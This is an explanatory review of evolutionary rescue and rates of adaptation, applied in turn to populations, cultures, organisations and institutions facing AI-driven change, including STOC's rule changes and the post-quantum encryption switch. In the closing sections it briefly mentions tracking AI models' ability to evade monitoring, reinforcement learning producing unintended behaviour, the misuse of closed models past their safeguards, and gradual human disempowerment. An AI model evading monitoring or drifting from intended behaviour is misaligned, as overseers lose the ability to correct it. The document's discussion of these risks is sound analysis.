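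Evolution also may not be enough to save Tasmanian devils, because the tumour that threatens them evolves too. In a 2024 model by Dale Clement and colleagues that let both evolve, the devils had a high probability of surviving for the next 50 generations and recovered more fully than in earlier models. Evolution may therefore be helping the devils recover without having been necessary for their survival. Uecker and colleagues cite the devils as a seemingly clear case of rescue that remains uncertain.

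### Resistance as unwanted rescue

The strongest evidence comes from the pathogens, tumours, weeds and insects that people are trying to eliminate. Doctors and farmers change the environment at a known time, often monitor both population size and genes afterwards, and repeat the treatment in many patients or fields. Although these are not controlled experiments, together they provide much of the evidence that a single wild population cannot.

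Uecker and colleagues cite 1995 data on patients with HIV. After treatment, the amount of viral RNA fell and then rose again, in the U-shaped curve that theory predicts. The researchers fitted a model of a shrinking drug-sensitive population and a growing resistant one. A 1977 study of cancer found the same shape and explained it the same way.

Treatment with several drugs at once nearly provides the missing comparison. A pathogen that could resist one drug with a single mutation needs several mutations to resist a combination, which makes resistance much less likely. Combinations have succeeded against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The comparison is imperfect because extra drugs may also kill the pathogen faster. It is also unclear whether combinations are always better than single drugs.

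Something similar happened in Germany during the Covid pandemic. Restrictions on contact were strict enough to make infections with the existing variant fall exponentially. The more transmissible alpha variant kept spreading under the same restrictions, so total cases fell and then rose. Because laboratories were counting the variants separately, the rebound was predictable while total cases were still falling. A conservation biologist who could count adapted and unadapted animals separately could make the same kind of forecast.

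Weeds and insects that are resistant to weedkillers and insecticides reduce harvests, and resistance in mosquitoes and other carriers of disease has contributed to millions of deaths. Spraying usually threatens the population in a particular field or district rather than the whole species, which often has plenty of unsprayed habitat elsewhere.

Some control strategies limit resistance by leaving some susceptible individuals alive. Certain crops produce insect-killing toxins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and farmers plant ordinary crops nearby as a refuge for susceptible insects. These insects mate with the few resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. In adaptive cancer therapy, doctors pause treatment once a tumour has shrunk, so that sensitive cells can regrow and compete with resistant ones. Uecker and colleagues point out that resistance in such settings is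 not strictly evolutionary rescue, because the sensitive population was not going to die out.

This evidence shows that rescue happens outside the laboratory, but it is less informative about how often it happens to endangered animals and plants. Pathogens and pests usually have huge populations and short generations, and they face one strong, consistent stress. Anstett and colleagues doubt that such cases are a good guide to climate change, which brings several stresses at once, some of them intermittent.

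### How rarely the evidence is complete

Climate change has prompted many studies of evolution in wild populations. Van Dis, in *Genetic adaptation of wild populations under climate change*, a review updated in October 2026, found 44 species that researchers had tested for genetic change over time with strong methods. Thirty-nine of them had changed in at least one population, as had 152 of the 253 populations tested. But for only three species did the evidence meet all four of the review's criteria:

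- the population changed genetically over time
- the change was associated with climate change
- fitness depended on the aspect of climate that had changed
- the population was continuous over time, which helps to rule out purely random genetic change

The count depends on the criteria. An earlier version, *Genetic adaptation to climate change in wild populations*, used slightly different criteria and judged five of 51 cases to be robust. Under both sets of criteria, fewer than one in ten cases had complete evidence of adaptation. Rescue is harder to establish than adaptation, and the criteria do not require that the population was declining or would have died out without adapting.

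Many of the studies compared only two points in time, which can be misleading. Field mustard in California evolved to flower earlier after each of two droughts, but wetter years in between reversed the change. A researcher who sampled the plants only before the first drought and after the wet years might have concluded that they had not evolved. The scarlet monkeyflower appears in the earlier version of the review among both the species that had changed and those that had not, because separate studies examined different populations and traits.

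Such evidence is scarce partly because it takes so much work to gather. The ecologist Jeff Diez, who was not involved in the monkeyflower study, told Prisco that showing this for one species had taken an extraordinary effort.

### The populations nobody sampled

Published cases probably also overstate how often species change genetically. Van Dis notes that studies finding no genetic change are less likely to be published, and may be harder to find because they use different terms. Only five of the 44 species in the review's current version showed no genetic change, and researchers had tested a single population for four of those five.

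Extinction causes a more basic bias, because biologists can only sample populations that still exist. In a hypothetical case, 200 populations suffer the same shock. A resistance variant spreads in 100 of them, and 30 of those survive. It fails to spread in the other 100, and 30 of those also survive, so the variant made no difference. A researcher who samples the 60 survivors will find 30 that crashed, evolved and recovered. Each of these will look like a rescue, and the researcher will not see the 70 populations that evolved but died out anyway.

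Studies that infer past rescues from present-day genomes, as in the killifish, are especially exposed to this problem. The monkeyflower and thale cress studies are less exposed because they began before anyone knew which populations would survive. Still, Wu and colleagues' count of eight recoveries in 30 gardens leaves out the six sites where every plant died in the first months. If the climate killed those plants, the fairer figure is eight out of 36.

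Samples stored in advance would reduce the bias, since they preserve the genes of populations that later disappear. Project Baseline, a seed bank in the United States, holds seeds from 10 to 20 populations of each of 65 plant species so that future researchers can grow them alongside descendants of the surviving populations.

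## How fast cultures and organisations adapt

The biological model has a critical rate because a population has heritable differences in a trait, selection acts on those differences, and the population shrinks when the trait lags too far behind the changing environment. A culture or an industry would have the same kind of critical rate if it had counterparts to all three. Arnscheidt and Rothman's suggestion that human societies are subject to rate-induced collapse depends on how closely those counterparts match the biological ones.

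*Culture* in this field means whatever people learn from each other, from recipes to laws. Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021) distinguish *organisations* from *institutions* in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*. Organisations are particular groups of people, such as one bank or one university. Institutions are the inherited rules on matters such as marriage or property, and a rule can outlive every organisation that follows it.

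### What plays each part

| In a biological population | In a culture or industry | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Heritable differences between individuals | Different techniques, rules and ways of organising | People invent variants to solve a problem they can see, whereas mutations arise blindly |
| Inheritance from parents | Teaching, imitation, written rules | People copy from anyone at any age, and can revive a practice from records |
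| Selection through births and deaths | Imitation of success, migration, bankruptcy, conquest | A practice can spread without anyone dying |
| Fewer than one surviving offspring per individual | Loss of people, money or members | The measures can disagree, and most have no natural replacement level |
| An optimum that moves regardless of what the population does | Changes in climate, technology, markets and rivals | People's own inventions move the optimum |

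The difference in selection matters most for a critical rate. Natural selection adapts a population through deaths and missed births, and the population survives only as long as it can replace those losses. Currie and colleagues describe three ways that competition between groups spreads an institution: groups that have it absorb others, other groups copy it, or people migrate to where it exists. Conquest causes losses like those of natural selection, but copying need not, since a town that copies its neighbour's drains only has to pay for building them. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, reviewed data on past societies and concluded that large-scale change came mainly from interactions between states, which included warfare as well as exchange and selective imitation.

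Decline is the part of evolutionary rescue that is hardest to match in cultures and organisations. Currie and colleagues give the example of the institutions that Spanish and Portuguese conquerors set up in Latin America, which sent wealth to Europe and later held back the region's economies. Those institutions lasted but served the people who lived under them badly, so whether they succeeded depends on how success is defined. *Hanging on to the Edges*, a sceptical account of Darwinian theories of culture, notes that social science journals contain few calculations of cultural fitness. Without a measure of fitness, nobody can find the speed of change at which it falls to one.

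Institutions also depend on each other, much as genetic correlations link traits. During the Covid pandemic, countries copied each other's restrictions, but the results seemed to vary with existing laws, public attitudes and wealth. A government that changes one rule may therefore benefit little until it changes several others.

The parallel between cultural and biological evolution can be useful without being exact. *Cultural Evolution*, an encyclopaedia entry, points out that researchers can study how learning alters adaptation without assuming that culture changes by anything like natural selection.

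### Copying others or learning for oneself

Copying takes little effort, but copied knowledge may be out of date, so the value of copying depends on how fast the environment changes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the theory. Based on their models, *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* suggests that social learning is basically a way of responding to environments that vary in time and space. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, by Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, predicts that learning is worthwhile for changes that take anywhere from less than a generation to a few thousand years. Populations probably responded to slower climate cycles, lasting tens of thousands of years, by evolving genetically and by moving.

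Many animals learn from each other, but far fewer accumulate culture, building up behaviour that no individual could invent alone. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson say this occurs only in humans, songbirds and perhaps chimpanzees.

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, reduced the choice between copying and independent learning to a simple model. The environment has two states, each of which calls for a different behaviour. The right behaviour adds an amount b to fitness and the wrong one subtracts it. In each generation there is a chance u that the environment is reshuffled, after which either state is equally likely. Independent learners always find the right behaviour, at a cost of a fraction c of the benefit. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation, at a smaller cost s. Copying can spread only if

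(1 − u) × (1 − s) > 1 − c

The left side is the benefit to a rare copier, whose information is one generation old because nearly everyone else learns independently. If learning independently reduces the benefit by 20% and copying does not reduce it, copying spreads only when u is below 20%, which is the critical rate of environmental change for copying. Below that rate, copiers increase until their information is so old that they do no better than independent learners. The table applies Rogers's formulas to these values.

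| Chance of a reshuffle per generation (u) | Share who copy | Share who behave correctly | Average benefit, as a share of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| 5% | 79% | 92% | 80% |
| 10% | 56% | 94% | 80% |
| 15% | 29% | 97% | 80% |
| 20% or more | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The last column shows Rogers's best-known result, that copying evolves without making the population any better off on average. Faster change does not make the population worse off either, because more people check the environment for themselves instead of copying. Crossing the critical rate ends copying but does not endanger the population.

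That holds only once the share of copiers has adjusted, and Rogers assumed that this share evolves genetically, which is slow. If u rises from 1% to 10% while 96% of the population still copies, Rogers's formula gives an average benefit of 29% of b instead of 80%. A population suited to slow change can therefore do very badly when change speeds up, even though it would do as well as before with fewer copiers.

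Simulations of individuals suggest that selection can eliminate independent learning during long calm periods between rare, large environmental changes. Behaviour then stops tracking the environment, and the next large change may wipe out the population. In the simulations, extinction became likely once everyone copied others instead of learning independently, unless they copied successful individuals.

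Rogers listed that kind of selective copying among the things the model leaves out. The model also excludes people who improve on what they copy or choose when to copy. *Model 19*, part of a tutorial on cultural evolution, describes "critical learners", who copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves wrong. They outcompete pure copiers and pure independent learners. With the costs in the table and u at 10%, a copied behaviour would be wrong 5% of the time in a population of critical learners, and their average benefit would be 99% of b if checking had no cost. But checking often takes considerable time or effort. The faults of a pension rule, for example, may take decades to appear, while a cook knows within an hour that a recipe has failed.

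Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, found in their models that greater cultural diversity improved adaptation in unstable environments, as greater genetic variance does in the biological model. They also found that a large share of the population kept copying even when the environment was highly unstable, so rapid change does not always drive out copying, although it does in Rogers's model.

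### Rescue by a new practice

Fogarty and Kandler (2020), in *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation*, extended the theory of evolutionary rescue to culture. In their model, a sudden change raises the death rate of people with an old practice by a fraction r, while a new practice lowers the death rate by a fraction q. One newcomer joins the population in each time step and copies the practice of an existing member. On average the population grows once the share of people with the new practice exceeds

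r / (q + r)

In one of their examples, r is 0.003 and q is 0.005, and the population recovers once 37.5% of its members have adopted the new practice. Whether it reaches that share in time depends on both how strongly newcomers prefer the new practice and how much the practice improves survival. A strong preference can save a population even when the survival benefit is too small to do so by itself. In genetic rescue from a single mutation, by contrast, the same advantage spreads the mutation and restores growth.

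Fogarty and Kandler suggest that such rescues may have given human populations time to adapt genetically. Warm clothing probably dates from around 500,000 to 600,000 years ago, when people moved into Europe, but at least some important genetic adaptations to cold became common there only 3,000 to 8,000 years ago. In the model, even a practice too weak to save the population could greatly delay its extinction.

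They also compared existing practices with inventions made in response to the change. Over a wide range of parameter values, an existing practice was more likely to take over than a new invention, even one that worked better, because several people might already use the existing practice. Inventions were more likely to take over mainly when the existing practice gave little benefit. But the model assumes that a useful invention is available immediately. It also covers only a single sudden change, so it shows that cultural rescue is possible but doesn't give a critical rate for steady change.

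### Measured rates of cultural change

*The cultural evolution of technology* calls speed the big difference between cultural and genetic evolution, and attributes the locally adapted tools of peoples such as the Central Inuit to the speed of cultural evolution. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested the assumption that culture evolves faster by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as arrowhead length and pot thickness, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies.

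Rates of both kinds look slower when measured over longer intervals, because changes in opposite directions cancel out and periods without change lower the average. Perreault therefore compared them over equal intervals. The percentages below are calculated from the fitted rates.

| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
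| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Artefacts change about one and a half times as fast as animals when measured over a year, and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. The difference is larger per generation, because many of the fastest-changing animals have short lives and Perreault assumed a human generation of 20 years. People can change their tools about as quickly as short-lived animals change their bodies, while keeping their long childhoods and large brains.

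Leroi and colleagues later compared pop music, cars, medical literature and nineteenth-century novels with moths, snails and Darwin's finches, and found similar rates of change, according to Scientific American. Biologists had studied those animals in the hope of seeing rapid evolution, so the animals' rates are probably at the upper end for biology. Perreault objects in Inside Science that these animals' generations last only about a year, and that culture should be compared with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi expects that computers, which the data did not include, would prove to evolve very fast.

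Neither comparison measures how fast culture can adapt, because the records do not show where the optimum was. Pots may get thinner because potters discover a better technique or because fashions change. Biologists face the same problem when they have a record of a trait but not of its optimum. The archaeological data may also miss the fastest changes, because a sudden change in artefacts can look like the arrival of a different people. Perreault warns that results from artefacts may not extend to social norms, institutions or political structures, where breaking with custom can bring punishment.

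### Why organisations resist change

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection favours organisations that are slow to change. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability requires stable routines, which are hard to alter, so organisations that succeed in ordinary conditions become slow to change as a result. Reorganising is also dangerous, because it disrupts those routines and uses up resources while opportunities pass by.

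Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its environment changes. A firm that needs five years to reorganise may be flexible in a market that changes every 30 years and inert in one that changes every two. This resembles the comparison between the duration of a change and a population's adaptation time, although Hannan and Freeman did not derive how fast an environment must change for organisations to fail.

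In a later formal version of the theory, selection favours inertia more strongly when managers are less able to predict the consequences of reorganising, as in complex organisations whose workings are hard to see. Patent records suggest that firms change more slowly as they age. But an old firm may change slowly because it already has a position worth keeping, so slow change does not prove that it has fallen behind.

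If individual organisations hardly change, an industry adapts mainly through the failure of old firms and the founding of new ones. This is closer to natural selection than anything else in the comparison, and the industry would shrink if change closed firms faster than founders replaced them. But a new firm does not need a parent, so an industry, unlike an extinct species, can be revived by founders from outside after every firm in it has closed. The critical rate of change may therefore be much lower for a firm than for its industry, and the industry's rate may be a poor guide to the rate for the society that buys its products.

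### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn made the gap between technology and institutions a subject of study in the 1920s. Ogburn (1922) observed that climate, geology and human biology were changing no faster than in the past, and that the unusually rapid changes were cultural. *William Fielding Ogburn*, an account of this work, describes *cultural lag* as the period of maladjustment between an invention and the later adjustment of the rules. One of Ogburn's main cases was compensation for accidents at work, where the law took decades to catch up with factory machinery. *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, gives the example of families that moved from farming to industry. The resulting problems lasted until societies developed compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws.

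Ogburn's lag is a delay in time, whereas the biological lag is a distance from the optimum. In the standard model of steady change, a population settles one adaptation time behind its optimum, so if the optimum moves twice as fast, the distance doubles but the delay stays the same. If institutions behaved this way, a constant 30-year delay in the law could do little harm while machines changed slowly and a great deal when they changed quickly.

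Ogburn's idea does not specify how large a lag a society can survive, and applying it requires someone to decide what full adjustment would be. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on the idea's reception, reports that critics attacked it as subjective. According to the thesis, the idea kept its appeal because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial.

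### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues that whole cultures are now drifting into harmful forms. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, because of wealth, health and peace, so selection among them is weaker. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and activists promote large cultural changes for reasons mostly unrelated to adaptation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* names falling birth rates as the clearest symptom, with mental illness, addiction and loneliness as possible others.

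Each step has a counterpart in the biological model. Fewer cultures mean less variation, peace means weaker selection, and economic growth means a faster optimum. If whole cultures were the individuals in the model, the critical rate would be falling while the speed of change rose. (The name is slightly misleading, since genetic drift is random and the changes Hanson describes often have a consistent direction.)

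Hanson's argument assumes that selection between cultures matters more than selection within them. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* sets out this premise, which Hanson bases on a similar claim about species. If it is wrong, the loss of separate cultures does less damage, because firms, cities and families within one culture still differ and copy each other's successes. Turchin and Gavrilets's review gives the premise some support, since interactions between states drove much of the large-scale change in the past. But those interactions included exchange and imitation, which do not require cultures to die. Kandler and Laland's result supports Hanson's concern about lost variety more directly. The argument still lacks a measurement of how much useful variation remains and how fast people select among it.

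Hanson argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that a culture copes better with rapid change when it relies on abstract norms, such as "be fair", rather than detailed customs, but passes on its values less accurately. People have to infer abstract norms from examples and may each infer something different.

### Deliberate reform and the question of direction

Richerson and colleagues reply to the fear that culture has escaped selection by pointing out that people can change their institutions on purpose, whereas a population of birds cannot recognise that it is laying too late and agree to lay earlier. Policy is largely an attempt to change institutions before natural selection does. For example, governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations to avoid further wars, with partial success.

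In a simple model of reform that Richerson and colleagues use, some people propose a new rule, others defend the old one, and the rule changes only when the new rule's supporters have more power than its opponents. Opinion may shift smoothly for years before the rule changes all at once, as happened with same-sex marriage. The model fits Turchin and Gavrilets's finding that past societies went through long periods of apparent stability broken by rapid change. It differs from the standard biological model, in which a population closes the same fraction of its lag every generation.

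Reform could still have a critical rate. In an invented example, conditions move away from an organisation's rule at a constant speed. The organisation gains enough support for reform when the gap reaches 2 units, takes five years to complete a reform, and fails if the gap exceeds 6 units.

| How the organisation reforms | Fastest survivable change (units per year) |
|---|---|
| New rule fits conditions when work on it began | 0.6 |
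| New rule fits conditions when it takes effect | 0.8 |
| As in the first row, but reform takes two and a half years | 1.2 |

Accurate forecasting raises the limit by a third, and halving the time needed for reform doubles it. With forecasting, as with plasticity, a strong response to an unreliable cue can do more harm than no response. Richerson and colleagues also argue that China did not need its one-child policy, because birth rates were already well into their decline when it began.

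Planning also requires agreement about where the optimum is. A bird's optimal laying date is the one that leaves the most surviving offspring. Societies have no such standard, and as Richerson and colleagues put it, "one person's cultural pathology is often another's true belief". Hanson, for example, treats falling birth rates as the main sign that modern culture is maladapted, while Richerson and colleagues credit them with largely averting the overpopulation that earlier generations feared. Both accept that birth rates have fallen, so better data on the speed of the fall would not settle the dispute.

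People agree more easily on narrower aims. Nearly everyone wants injured workers to be looked after, so a historian can compare factory accidents with the compensation the law provided, and count how many years the law lagged behind.

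## Institutions under AI-driven change

Comparing an institution with a population tracking a moving optimum requires knowing how fast AI changes the institution's surroundings and how fast the institution responds. AI companies and independent testers closely track the progress of AI models, but there are fewer measurements of how that progress affects a particular institution. Two cases from late 2026 have dates and numbers.

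### What has sped up

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the *log-perplexity* of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text it has not seen. A lower figure means better prediction.

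*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

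The faster pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, and that two years of research then produced results at about the point where the line bends. If so, part of the acceleration is a single jump, and progress could slow again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the sample of test text is small.

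Whatever its cause, the acceleration does not mean that society is changing seven times as fast. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own computer code, rather than how well it performs tasks. The measurement also covers only *pretraining*, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not the later *reinforcement learning*, in which rewards teach it to solve problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes four other measures of capability, one of which showed no acceleration. A more capable model changes nothing for a court or a school until somebody uses it. The movement of an institution's optimum has to be measured in units that suit the institution, such as the number of papers a committee has to read or the cost of breaking a code.

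### A conference that doubled in a year

STOC is one of the two main yearly conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference exists to select the best papers and to let researchers meet and learn about new work. AI threatens both purposes, because people can now use it to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field.

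The optimum here is the set of rules that would best serve those purposes for the papers now arriving, and the lag is how far the current rules fall short of it. STOC would fail if its committee could no longer discuss submissions properly, or if speakers could not answer basic questions about their own results. Unlike a shrinking population, a failing conference might have more papers than ever.

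| Conference | Submissions compared with the previous edition |
|---|---|
| SODA 2027 (theory) | up 50% |
| ITCS 2027 (theory) | up 66% |
| STOC 2027 (theory) | about 800 to 1,665, up 108% |
| ICLR 2027 (machine learning) | 20,000 to 60,000, up 200% |

The figure of 1,665 comes from STOC's public list of submissions. The number may have fallen since, because any paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would have about 17 papers to read, compared with about eight if there were 800 submissions.

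The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, possibly many more, and changed the rules before they arrived. Nobody may be an author on more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. An author must explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

These rules differ in how well they would cope with further change. The limit of five restrains prolific authors, but it doesn't limit the number of new submitters. Reviewing with AI raises the committee's capacity, which can grow further as the tools improve. The video rule asks for evidence that authors understand their results, because a result is no longer good evidence of understanding when AI makes results easy to produce.

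STOC responded quickly, since the new rules took effect in the same edition in which submissions doubled. Whether it responded well is unknown. Its call for papers sets decisions for 1 February 2027 and the meeting for June, so the organisers will not know for months whether the talks are good. The limit may have prevented an even larger rise in submissions, but there is no STOC held under the old rules in the same year to compare with.

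The sister conference, FOCS, is still consulting its members. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026), in *FOCS community survey*, are collecting opinions until 4 January 2027 on many of the measures STOC adopted and on how to cope with "several generations of substantial improvements within the cycle of one conference". They also ask which traditional goals should remain a priority, so FOCS members have yet to agree where the optimum is. One advantage of waiting is that FOCS can copy whatever worked at STOC.

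If the rise in submissions was a single jump, one revision of the rules may be enough. If submissions doubled every year, STOC would receive about 6,700 papers for its 2029 edition. It would then need a committee of nearly 400 to keep the load at 17 papers per member, or reviewers who could each handle four times as many. One year's figures aren't enough to distinguish a single jump from sustained growth, although ICLR's rise from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 submissions over two years looks more like a trend.

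### Replacing encryption before someone breaks it

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, an encryption method that much of the secure internet relies on. *Post-quantum cryptography* is encryption meant to withstand such machines. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to it. The most important systems must switch their keys by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031.

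The optimum is encryption that will resist the best attack for as long as the data must stay secret. The lag is the share of important systems that fall short of this, and a failure occurs when an attacker reads a secret or forges a signature. An attack can expose messages sent years before it became possible, because adversaries already store encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. Suppose the old encryption is last used in 2035. A message sent that day that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no workable attack appears before 2045.

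In November 2026 the target came into question. An internal Anthropic model had found new results about *lattices*, the mathematical structures underlying the main US post-quantum standards. Anthropic shared them with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure of the kind the US standards use.

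The new attack needs vastly more computation to break the standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It matters because it shows that scaling the standards up in a certain way would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. Other results in the same papers strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

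Matishak and Martin report that on 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch. The next day NIST (2026), the US standards agency, expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI then said that the discoveries behind the NSA's call were separate from the lattice papers. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practical use. Without details of those other discoveries, outsiders can't say how far the optimum has moved.

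The agencies made announcements within days, but the planned switch to new equipment takes about four years for the most important systems and about nine for the rest. The NSA warns that organisations buying hardware without quantum-resistant protection now may have to replace it later at great cost. For systems that cannot change yet, it suggests stopgaps such as longer RSA keys.

The lattice results also mean that an organisation might hurry to adopt a new standard and then have to replace it. CIRG still recommends continuing the move, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also advises building systems whose encryption schemes operators can replace quickly, which would shorten the adaptation time for the next change. It encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and wants standards bodies to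 approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones. These alternatives would serve the same purpose as standing variation because they would exist before anyone needed them, although institutions, unlike populations, have to pay to maintain them.

### The time before a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper argues that keeping a capability from spreading becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so societies also need ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. Against AI-assisted hacking, for example, the law could deter some attackers, better software could stop others, and backups could limit the losses.

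This work has to happen between the first sign of a capability and the time when anyone can use it without restriction. One rough measure of that interval is how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

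Both cases look slow compared with these gaps. STOC revises its rules once a year, so a capability can appear and spread between two editions. Even the most urgent part of the encryption switch will take about seven times as long as the widest gap. Operators who waited for a demonstrated attack before starting would be years too late, so they have to act on forecasts.

The gap only approximates the time defenders have to prepare. It can overstate that time, because people can also misuse a closed model if they get past its safeguards. It can understate it when a lab finds a capability in an unreleased model and warns those affected, as Anthropic did when it gave cryptographers two weeks with the lattice results. The gap is a delay, like Ogburn's cultural lag, so faster AI progress would give defenders a larger change to prepare for in the same six months.

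### Who sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, the curve that bent in February 2026 is a poor guide to how fast institutions' surroundings will change. They still urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

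The encryption case partly supports them, since the slow step is replacing equipment, and better models do not remove that step by themselves. The conference case is harder to reconcile with their view, because an organisation that adopts AI slowly still cannot control how fast outsiders adopt it. Thousands of authors could write papers with AI without anyone's permission, and this affected STOC within a year. Slow organisational change therefore delays the benefits of AI inside an organisation without necessarily protecting it from what others do with AI. Whether an institution has time to adapt depends largely on how easily outsiders can put demands on it.

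In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that people could lose influence over their institutions without any sudden change. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI gradually replaces those contributions, there will be less pressure on these systems to serve human interests, and people will have less power to correct them. Changes in one system can reinforce changes in the others, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence politics.

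In terms of the population models, human influence helps keep institutions close to an optimum that is good for people. Kulveit and colleagues describe that influence weakening, so an economy could grow quickly while drifting away from what people need, and good economic figures would hide the failure. Slower change would not prevent this unless people used the time to secure their influence.

The argument describes mechanisms but includes no estimate of how fast influence declines. Institutions can also resist the process. STOC, for example, still requires human authors and leaves decisions to human reviewers. But if AI produces the best results and a rival outlet accepts them without requiring that a human understand them, STOC may have to relax its rules or lose standing. The disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is therefore partly about whether institutions facing competition can keep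 people in roles that AI could fill more cheaply.

### Proposals to limit the pace

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposed measure is Pachocki's log-perplexity. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own curve and offering to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using log-perplexity as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the details in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

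The measure does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index, at 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the less capable model first. Labs could also game the measure easily, by changing their training so that the figure worsens while the model does not. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that departs from what people intended.

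Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz shares some of the doubts about the measure but still considers it useful. He wants each lab to publish how it changes from one of its models to the next, even if the figures aren't comparable between companies. An older paper, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), explains that regulators liked the pretraining stage because scaling it up takes scarce resources that governments can track, such as computing power and energy, and because its results were roughly predictable. Tracking those resources gives governments less warning as more progress comes from other sources.

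None of these metrics measures how fast conditions change for a conference or a bank. Even with a perfect measure of AI capability, we still would not know how much adaptation a delay makes possible.

### Would a short delay help?

In Arnscheidt and Rothman's model, the total amount of a fast change matters more than its speed. If the same is true for institutions, a short delay in AI progress should help an institution only if it adapts during the delay. This is an inference from population models, not a finding about institutions.

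In a simple invented example, an organisation learns of a change that will be complete in three months. Once it starts adapting, it closes the same fraction of its remaining gap to the new conditions each month, as populations do in the standard model. The table gives the share of the gap that remains when the change is complete.

| Adaptation time | No delay | Six-month delay, not used | Six-month delay, used |
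|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 61% | 22% |
| 1 year | 78% | 78% | 47% |
| 5 years | 95% | 95% | 86% |

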